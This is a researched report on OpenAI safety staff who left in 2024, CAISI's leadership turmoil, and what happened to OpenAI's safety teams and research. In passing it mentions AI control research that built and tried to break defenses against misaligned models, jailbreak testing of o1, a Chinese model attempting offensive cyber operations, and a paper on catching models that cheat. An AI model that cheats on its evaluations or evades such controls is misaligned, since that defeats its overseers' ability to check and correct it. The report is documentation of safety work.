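None of the researchers who left in 2024 is known to have gone directly from OpenAI into government. Several of their next jobs are unconfirmed, so one of them could have taken an official post without publicity. Collin Burns is the only one known to have joined the government later. In April 2026 the Trump administration chose him to lead CAISI, the government's AI testing body, and removed him after four days.

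In 2024 CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had created in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Someone leaving OpenAI in 2024 could have found relevant work there, but the jobs soon became insecure. Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. That month Trump announced plans to dismiss 497 NIST employees on probation, according to Lawfare. Probation at American agencies typically lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff had not finished theirs, Fortune (2025) reported. Anyone who had joined directly from OpenAI in May 2024 would have been at risk. The planned dismissals came too late to influence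 decisions made in 2024, but they gave later recruits a reason to hesitate.

### What CAISI does

CAISI tests AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping someone break into computer systems or make a chemical weapon. Companies agree to give it access to their models, often before release. It also helps write voluntary standards and assesses foreign models. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

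The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) pointed out that CAISI depends on the goodwill of the firms it examines, because no law requires them to take part. Its budget is $10 million a year, only about 50% more than Miles Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, hoped to spend on a staff of 14. The British institute gets about eight times as much as CAISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

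NIST's official description of the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits its evaluations of dangerous capabilities to "demonstrable risks", whereas Burns's Superalignment work was on future systems. But he knew how two of the leading companies trained and tested their models, and as director he would have overseen the government's tests of both companies' models.

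### Burns's appointment and removal

Burns's last job had been at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in 2026, talks had broken down over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared it a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that the company had made available to only about 40 organizations because of its strong hacking abilities.

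The Commerce Department said very little about Burns. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, The Daily Signal reported on April 23. A spokesman announced that the next director would be Chris Fall, who led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and praised Fall's scientific leadership. Neither the official nor the spokesman was reported as mentioning Anthropic.

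The explanation involving Anthropic comes from the press. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, The Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign and that he was removed after the White House discovered he had worked for Anthropic. The Next Web also attributed his removal to his ties to the company, without naming a source. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wrote that "many believe" hostility toward Burns's former employer was behind it. Khanna cited the Post's report and added little to it beyond evidence of what people suspected. None of these accounts names the person who made the decision.

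Accounts also differ on whether Burns had started work. The Daily Signal's unnamed sources said he was still "in the onboarding process" when the department chose Fall, and the site amended its story, which had originally said Burns would leave CAISI. Khanna wrote that the administration ousted Burns four days into his tenure, and the Associated Press also reported that he was hired and then fired. Both versions could be true, since a new director may hold the job while still completing the paperwork.

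Burns's June 2025 paper listed Anthropic, so it's odd that the White House would have needed to learn where he had worked. The Commerce Department probably knew his background and chose him anyway, and the White House objected when it found out. No official has publicly confirmed this.

The appointment also posed an ordinary conflict of interest. CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a director who had just left Anthropic might favor it or appear to. The department could have given this as its reason without mentioning the Pentagon dispute, but is not reported to have done so. What Burns did after April 2026 is unconfirmed.

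### CAISI after Burns

Fall served for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on July 20, and an official said his appointment was always intended to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April announcement, which called him the "next Director" and, as quoted by The Daily Signal, did not mention a short stay. Khanna wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted Fall as well. The department's account and Khanna's can't both be complete, and neither gives much detail.

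Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST, a job he had started three weeks earlier. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026). The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but on November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center still didn't have one. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

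The White House was also taking more control of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. If that's right, a permanent director may have much less authority than the title suggests.

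In November, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought a closer connection to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

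The center had also stopped publishing its research. Khanna had complained in August that its latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, although Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study both and publish results where appropriate. Publishing matters more for a testing body that can't block a release than for most regulators, because it relies on customers and legislators to act on its warnings.

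### Former OpenAI researchers who entered government earlier

The best-known former OpenAI researchers in government were not part of the 2024 departures. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked there from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2024, the US government named him head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute, as CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI’s Head of AI Safety* (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI the same month, so readers could mistake Christiano's appointment for one of the 2024 departures.

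Paul Christiano's job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. On September 9, 2026, he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) wrote that he had "served" as a senior adviser at CAISI, which suggests that he had left, but the foundation described the position as current. It said he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is also a nonvoting observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

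Recusal lets Christiano hold both positions, but CAISI loses his help with the work it originally hired him to do. A director could hardly agree to the same recusal, because evaluations are much of the center's purpose. This partly explains why the government might treat an adviser with a current role at OpenAI more leniently than a director who used to work at Anthropic. Still, Burns had left Anthropic, while Christiano was joining OpenAI's board. This contrast makes it more likely that Burns lost the job because of the dispute with Anthropic rather than a general objection to industry connections.

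Geoffrey Irving led OpenAI's Reflection team and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He left DeepMind in December 2023 to join what is now the UK AI Security Institute, so he must have left OpenAI before 2024. He started at the institute in April 2024 as a research director and later became its chief scientist.

Irving's essay *Reflections on AISI* gives a much more positive account of government work than the events at CAISI would suggest. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. He found that the institute's research influenced policy unusually directly, and that bureaucratic obstacles had in many ways eased over time. He thought success brought more freedom, because officials who saw results were willing to let the institute keep doing things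 differently.

He also said the institute studied risks that companies had not yet dealt with. When it began research on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it has the wrong aims, no developer had such protections, so its researchers built simulated defenses and tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor their models' actions. The institute's research is closer to the long-term safety work that OpenAI lost than CAISI's focus on demonstrable risks is.

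Irving was recruiting for the institute when he wrote the essay and planned to remain an adviser, so he had some reason to emphasize its strengths. He was leaving to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a research organization working on aligning superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed him on its podcast.

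Jade Leung, who became the British institute's chief technology officer, also left OpenAI before 2024. Counting her, Irving and Christiano among those who left in 2024 would greatly overstate how many went into government.

### Testimony to the Senate

Saunders, who held no government job, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024, seven months after he resigned. He spoke about AGI, which he thought might arrive in as little as three years, and OpenAI's preparations for it. He warned that AGI could carry out cyberattacks by itself or help people create new biological weapons, and said that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing.

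Saunders's most specific claim in his testimony was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a related complaint in his memo to the board, although he was worried about foreign actors. Two accounts of weak security from former members of the same team are better evidence than one, but neither shows that anyone stole a model.

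Saunders asked for better whistleblower protection and for independent testing of AI systems before and after release. Such testing would have required a body like CAISI with legal powers. Almost two years later, companies still took part in CAISI's tests voluntarily, so his testimony had not led to the testing law he wanted. It did put an insider's account of OpenAI's security and testing on the public record, and senators could question him about it.

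## How concentrated the destinations were

At least 21 people who worked on long-term safety left OpenAI in 2024, and Anthropic hired at least seven of them. Nine others went to nine different places, and the destinations of the remaining five are unconfirmed. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) reports that Steven Bills, one of the seven, joined Anthropic.

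### The concentration index

The concentration index, H, is the sum of the squared shares of leavers at each destination:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Here s₁ is the fraction of the group that went to one destination, s₂ the fraction that went to another, and so on. Economists use the same formula to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. H is 1 if everyone went to the same place, and it falls as people spread out.

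The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of destinations. If four employers each take a quarter of the leavers, H is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If eight of ten leavers join one employer and the other two go to separate places, H is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. The effective number is then about 1.5, even though there are three destinations, because most of the leavers joined the same employer.

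### First destinations

The table gives the index for three groups: the ten people Goldman named as having left, not counting her source, Daniel Kokotajlo; the seven of the twelve people who wrote the Superalignment team's 2023 paper who are known to have left; and the full list of 21. It also splits the full list by type of work. The last row uses latest known positions instead of first destinations.

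| Group | People | Known at Anthropic | Unknown | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by Goldman | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.40–0.82 | 1.2–2.5 |
| Authors of the 2023 paper | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.39–0.55 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Full list | 21 | 7 | 5 | 0.14–0.35 | 2.9–7.0 |
| Full list, technical staff | 14 | 7 | 4 | 0.29–0.63 | 1.6–3.5 |
| Full list, policy staff | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.14–0.18 | 5.4–7.0 |
| Full list, latest positions | 21 | 5 | 6 | 0.09–0.30 | 3.4–10.8 |

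The ranges for H account for people whose destinations are unknown. The low value is for the case where each of them went somewhere no one else on the list did. The high value is for the case where they all went to the group's most common destination, which is Anthropic in every row except the one for policy staff. For the full list, the low value is based on seven people at Anthropic and 14 each at a different place, so H is (7² + 14) ÷ 21², or 0.14. The high value is based on 12 at Anthropic and nine each at a different place, which gives 0.35.

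Each person who works independently counts as a separate destination. Jonathan Uesato's destination counts as unknown because the evidence that he joined Anthropic is indirect. If he did join, the low value rises to 0.52 for Goldman's ten and 0.17 for the full list. The calculation also assumes that Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov went straight to Anthropic, although their start dates are unclear.

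The destinations of Goldman's ten and the paper's authors were therefore quite concentrated, with an effective number of about two. Destinations across the full list were much less concentrated, mainly because the list includes policy staff, none of whom is known to have joined Anthropic.

### Technical and policy staff

At least half of the 14 technical staff went to Anthropic. The table lists seven people as policy staff, and the six whose destinations are known all went to different places. Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Gretchen Krueger clearly worked on policy or governance, while Richard Ngo and Steven Adler are harder to classify.

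This difference is probably not due to chance. Ten technical and six policy staff have known destinations, and seven of those 16 people, all technical, joined Anthropic. If the seven had been picked at random, all of them would have been technical about 1% of the time. The figure rises to 7% if Ngo and Adler count as technical, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

Research like Jan Leike's requires large models and a lot of computing power, which few employers can offer. Someone who writes about regulation or forecasts AI progress needs much less and may be more credible outside the industry, which is partly why Brundage chose a nonprofit.

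### Latest positions

The leavers have spread out since 2024. John Schulman and Burns have left Anthropic, and nobody on the list is known to have joined it from another employer since. The low value of H falls from 0.14 to 0.09 for the full list and from 0.40 to 0.22 for Goldman's ten.

Lilian Weng was also at Thinking Machines Lab with Schulman, but she announced in late July 2026 that she was leaving. She said that being a cofounder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), The Information reported days later that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones. If that report is correct, she is the only person on the list known to have gone back.

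Adler has also moved on from purely independent work. He cofounded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). This doesn't change H, because he was already counted as the only person at his destination.

The latest positions are less certain than the first ones. The evidence that Bills worked at Anthropic dates from 2024, and the evidence for Markov dates from April 2025. Pavel Izmailov counts as an Anthropic employee here, although he is also a professor at New York University. If any of the three has left, the index could be lower still.

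### Small groups and missing people

H cannot be lower than 1 divided by the number of people, so small groups tend to score higher. Seven people who all went to different destinations would score 0.14, the same as the low value for the full list, in which seven people shared an employer.

The chance that two different people picked at random went to the same place is a fairer way to compare groups of different sizes. It is 33% to 80% for Goldman's ten, 29% to 48% for the paper's authors and 10% to 31% for the full list. The groups stay in the same order, but one person can still change the result a lot. If Kirchner had gone somewhere none of the paper's other authors went, their low value of H would have been 0.27 instead of 0.39.

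Founders get more news coverage, which probably lowers H, the measure of concentration, for the full list. Ilya Sutskever, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Brundage all started organizations, and each one adds a new destination. The destinations of the less prominent people missing from the list may well have been more concentrated.

Anthropic's researchers publish papers that name their employer, so if someone has worked there since 2024, there is fairly likely to be a public record of it by now. There is none for Jeffrey Wu, Yuri Burda or William Saunders, whose destinations are unknown. I therefore put little weight on the high values in the table, which require all of them to have joined Anthropic.

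The index also covers only people who left. OpenAI reportedly offered researchers who were thinking of joining Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, citing Reuters). Anyone who accepted such an offer is missing from the index, so more people may have wanted to join Safe Superintelligence than the one person known to have gone there.

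Some of the destinations are also connected to each other. Aschenbrenner's fund counts as a separate destination, but much of its money is reportedly in Anthropic shares. Axios described the leading AI companies as a tightly connected ecosystem in which rivals invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool of researchers.

### Did Anthropic take more than its share?

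A large employer that is hiring quickly will attract many people from any rival, so the seven moves to Anthropic are surprising only if seven is more than would be expected from its general recruitment.

Most OpenAI employees stayed. Sherwood News asked Live Data Technologies, a workforce data company, to trace the 702 people who had signed the November 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman. Only 41 of them, or 6%, had left by September 2024, compared with at least seven of the twelve people who wrote the 2023 paper. The 6% is probably too low for the company as a whole, because public job records are often out of date and several of the safety researchers who left were missing from that copy of the letter. But those problems are too small to explain the difference between the two groups.

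Later data from the same company showed that OpenAI's leavers had gone to more than 150 companies since 2023, according to TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider analysis. Only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines had taken more than 15 each. According to Yu's guide to jobs at OpenAI, the data came from 1,300 LinkedIn profiles, and most leavers went to smaller startups, venture capital firms or universities. If that is right, the four biggest recruiters together took less than half of OpenAI's leavers, while Anthropic alone took at least half of the technical safety staff.

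Google DeepMind offers a closer comparison, because its figures cover only researchers and advanced engineers. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported these figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. They imply an H between 0.13 and 0.18, assuming no other employer took more than OpenAI did. The technical safety staff who left OpenAI had an H of at least 0.29, or 0.23 after correcting for the small size of the group.

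Seven of the 14 technical leavers joined Anthropic. At DeepMind's rate of 25%, three or four would have, and the chance of seven or more would be about 4%. This calculation assumes that each person decided independently, but Leike was openly recruiting his former colleagues. Anthropic was much smaller in 2024 than in 2026, which makes the seven moves more striking.

The most widely quoted numbers on this subject come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, compared with the reverse, was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic also kept 80% of its recruits to the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

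These figures cover engineers and employees in general, so they can't show what safety researchers did. SignalFire drew the retention figures from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. SignalFire also invests in companies and uses its data to help them hire, a service the report advertises.

Company size may account for part of the 8 to 1 ratio. OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300 in late 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. If employees at both companies had been equally likely to switch, about 2.6 people would have moved to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. If it didn't, the adjusted ratio would be closer to 3 to 1, still clearly in Anthropic's favor.

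SignalFire's second report (2026) did not update either figure. It covered the mix of jobs at AI companies and found that these companies were coming to resemble ordinary technology companies, with large sales, finance and recruiting departments.

Zeki's data is the best available update. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7. Fast growth inflates this ratio, since a company that doubles its staff hires many people even if its employees are unhappy. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%.

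The growth rates and hiring ratios together give a rough estimate of departures. If each company started a year with 100 researchers, Anthropic would lose about seven while growing by 152% and hiring 22 people for every departure, and OpenAI would lose about 21 while growing by 97% and hiring 5.7 for every departure. The estimate is rough because it combines average growth since 2022 with hiring ratios for a single year, but Anthropic does seem to have kept its researchers better as well as hired faster.

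### The size of the field

About 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, by a rough count covering some 70 organizations. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical areas. The table gives the number of people working on technical safety at some of the better-known organizations.

| Organization | Technical safety staff, 2025 |
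|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 10 |

These numbers are partly guesses based on websites and published research. They leave out Safe Superintelligence and people who work on safety at organizations that don't describe themselves as working on it. Some people in the field think the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind are low. The total is probably also out of date, since AI safety training fellowships were on course to produce at least 2,000 graduates in 2026.

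A newer estimate, from Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, is much higher for OpenAI. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives a total of about 373 safety staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. It puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind combined.

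Six months of hiring can't explain the difference between 15 and 200 people, so the two figures must cover different jobs. The larger figure probably includes staff who work on misuse, content rules and the safety of current products, although the summary doesn't define it. By that broader measure, OpenAI had more safety staff than Anthropic in 2026.

In the 2025 count, Anthropic's 40 researchers were about 7% of the technical field outside OpenAI. If the 14 technical leavers had joined organizations in proportion to their existing staff, only about one would have gone to Anthropic.

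But people join organizations that have vacancies. The technical field was growing by about 21% a year. If Anthropic's safety staff grew as fast as its research staff overall, it would have added about 61 people in a year, compared with about 119 at all the other organizations outside OpenAI. Anthropic would then have had a third of the new jobs and hired about five of the 14. With that expected number, seven or more would join Anthropic by chance about one time in six. If Anthropic had 100 safety researchers instead of 40, the same calculation would give about eight.

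Anthropic took far more of OpenAI's technical safety staff than its size would suggest, but perhaps no more than its hiring rate would suggest. The effect of its hiring rate is hard to separate from its appeal as an employer, because a company can only grow that quickly if people want to work there.

Safety researchers across the field were much less concentrated than those who left OpenAI. For the 2025 count, H is about 0.03, equivalent to about 30 organizations of equal size. If Anthropic had 200 technical safety researchers, H would be 0.08, equivalent to about 12. Moving seven people from OpenAI to Anthropic raises the field's H by less than 0.001. The departures changed OpenAI's teams far more than they changed the distribution of safety researchers across the field.

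## What remained of safety work at OpenAI

None of the five people who led OpenAI's safety groups at the start of 2024 still led one at the end of the year. Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Lilian Weng had left the company, and Aleksander Madry had moved to other research. OpenAI kept two of the groups, Safety Systems and Preparedness, under new heads.

| Team | Leaders since the start of 2024 | Known size | What happened to it |
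|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike | 15 to 25 | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Brundage | Unknown | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | 6 or 7 | Began in September 2024, ended by February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | 4 in December 2023 | Continued |
| Safety Systems | Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain (interim) | About the same as Superalignment in 2023 | Continued, under the research division from July 2026 |

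### Superalignment after its leaders resigned

OpenAI confirmed the end of Superalignment within days of Leike's resignation. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company meet its safety goals. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who belonged to the team during a two-year leave at OpenAI, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the team "is being split up and merged into other teams". He planned to spend his last months there on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in AI-written text so that software can recognize it later. That work was useful for the products of 2024 but did not address superintelligence.

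OpenAI never published a list of where the others went, but some stayed in alignment research. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", the team's 2023 paper, had twelve authors. Five of them are not known to have left by August 2024, and three of those five (Manas Joglekar, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao) co-wrote OpenAI safety papers over the following year. The company had kept some of the researchers but no longer had a team with its own leaders, a four-year deadline and a publicly promised share of its computing power.

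Superalignment got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's account of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Jeremy Kahn's sources had given no figure in 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team without providing the rest of the 20% it had promised.

John Schulman took over as scientific lead for alignment when Leike left, but resigned less than three months later to join Anthropic. Mia Glaese was head of alignment by July 2026, according to Gizmodo, though it is unclear when she started.

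### The Safety and Security Committee

In late May 2024, less than two weeks after Superalignment ended, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Its four directors were Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and it had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (Morris, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, 2024). Five employees also joined: Madry, Weng, Schulman, the security chief Matt Knight and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By the end of the year, three of them had left the company or their safety posts.

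The board committee was a different kind of body from Superalignment, although Morris described it as a new team with the same task. Superalignment ran experiments on how to control future systems, while the committee reviews decisions about systems that OpenAI has built or is about to build. It can delay a risky release, but these reviews don't replace research on how to align a superintelligence.

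The committee's obvious weakness was that Altman sat on it and so helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he couldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026.

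### Madry and the Preparedness team

OpenAI moved Madry out of Preparedness in July 2024. According to Obsolete, the company gave his safety responsibilities to another team and "effectively deprioritized" them. OpenAI said he would still do core safety work in a new research job, and a 2025 paper he co-wrote on catching models that cheat gives that some support. But he no longer ran the team that decided how dangerous a new model was, which had been one of the few safety jobs at OpenAI that directly affected releases.

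Quiñonero Candela, his successor, moved to other work in 2025. OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness that December. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, a senior safety specialist from Anthropic, the company Leike and Schulman had joined after leaving OpenAI.

Meanwhile, OpenAI grew by nearly 1,000 employees in a year, to about 1,700 by October 2024, Obsolete reported. If Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate is right, the share of staff working on AGI safety fell from about 4% before the departures to about 1% by the autumn, not counting new safety hires. Even if no safety researchers had left, OpenAI's growth would have cut the share to less than 2%.

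### The end of AGI Readiness

Brundage announced his resignation and the end of his team, AGI Readiness, in the same message to colleagues. The economic research group, which had been part of the team until recently, would report to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining staff would join other teams, and Brundage was working with Achiam to move some of the projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was putting together.

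OpenAI publicly praised Brundage's plans for independent research and said it was excited to follow his work. As Meyer quoted it, the statement gave no reason for ending the team. Meyer suggested that OpenAI had gradually narrowed Brundage's job by hiring senior policy staff above and around him, and that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage didn't respond to questions about this, and in his own account he mentions restrictions on publishing instead.

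Rosie Campbell testified for Elon Musk's side in May 2026 that OpenAI told her the readiness team would be dissolved and let its members look for other jobs in the company. She didn't see any that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done".

That report misdates the end of Superalignment. According to it, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both AGI Readiness and Superalignment. Brundage had announced the end of AGI Readiness in October, which roughly fits, but Superalignment had been gone since May, as Aaronson wrote at the time. Campbell may have misremembered, or the reporter may have combined two separate events. Her account is good evidence of the choice her own team faced, but not of when Superalignment ended.

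She had emphasized different reasons when she resigned. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, her farewell message said she was troubled by how the company's culture had changed since so many important colleagues left, and that she thought she could do more for safety from outside. This is compatible with her testimony, since someone who loses their team and can't find similar work among the remaining colleagues has both sets of reasons to leave.

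OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Campbell about computing power, which the company pays for partly through its commercial deals. She agreed that commercial products needed a great deal of it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." That answer is open to doubt, because Leike had complained that his safety team was short of computing power, and experiments on the most capable models are hard to do without it.

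### Mission Alignment under Achiam

On September 25, 2024, the day Mira Murati resigned as chief technology officer, Altman announced that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. By early 2026 it had six or seven people.

Mission Alignment tried to make OpenAI pursue the right aims, whereas Superalignment had tried to make an AI system do so. Gizmodo called Mission Alignment the apparent successor to Superalignment, probably because of the name, but the two teams had little else in common. Mission Alignment was closer to a replacement for AGI Readiness, from which it took some projects.

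Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that OpenAI had disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that such reorganizations were routine in a fast-moving company. Achiam became chief futurist, a new job studying how AI would change the world.

In May 2026, Achiam testified in Musk's lawsuit, a few days after Campbell had testified for the other side. He was among several witnesses who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit, according to Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*. He recalled Musk calling him a "jackass" years earlier for questioning Musk's commitment to safety. Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, thanked Achiam after that incident, and he received a small golden statue of a donkey.

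Achiam's testimony matters because he had been at OpenAI through both of the later reorganizations and still defended the company. He was an employee when he testified, while Campbell was a former employee whose team the company had closed. Two months later, on July 8, Achiam announced that he would leave on July 24 after nine years. He said there was no particular reason, according to 秦's *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (2026).

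Achiam's departure is easy to confuse with Heidecke's, which became public the same week. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) describes a safety and policy executive leaving on July 24. That is Achiam's departure date, although "safety chief" better describes Heidecke.

### Safety moves under research

Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024. His team worked on aligning OpenAI's models and testing them for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that this reorganization was the second such merger in less than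 two years.

Chen explained that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. A spokesperson added that a company can't make good safety decisions without understanding what its models can do, or good research decisions without understanding the risks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026).

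There is a reasonable case for this. A separate safety team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, too late for the easiest fixes, while researchers who work alongside the people training the model can object earlier. Glaese had also co-written two of OpenAI's main alignment papers. The danger is that one manager is now responsible for both the pace of research and the checks on it. When the two conflict, she has to decide between them before anyone more senior hears about it, unless her staff go over her head.

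Gizmodo compared running safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, but conceded that there was no direct evidence OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. In mid-August, Axios, citing Wired, reported that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were still going through a "messy" reorganization. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal had left in July.

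These exits were part of a much larger change in management before OpenAI's planned stock market listing, in which the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer also left. One of Axios' sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, though none of the reports applies that description to Heidecke or Achiam in particular. Safety work lost its leaders, as it had in 2024, and everyone who had taken over one of the teams from the original leaders had now moved on.

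### What the remaining researchers produced

OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety staff, but it still published a lot of good research after Superalignment ended. Four studies give a fair idea of the quality and direction of that work.

**Deliberative alignment.** In December 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to teach safety rules to models that reason in writing before they answer. Their authors included Heidecke, Jain, Glaese and Andrea Vallone, who later joined Leike at Anthropic. Earlier methods showed a model many examples of good answers and left it to work out the rules. In *Deliberative Alignment*, the researchers taught it the rules directly:

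1. They gave a model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and had it reason about the policy before answering.
2. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the best.
3. They trained the model on the surviving examples with the policy text removed, so that it had to remember the rules and when to apply them.
4. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model earned higher scores for answers that the grader thought followed the policy.

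People wrote the safety policies but not the example answers used in training. OpenAI tested the resulting model, o1, with jailbreaks, counting only the most effective tenth for each harmful request. On a scale where 1 is completely safe, o1 scored 0.88 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.37. The new model also answered 93% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse more. The comparison with GPT-4o exaggerates the method's effect, though, because o1 was also more capable in other ways.

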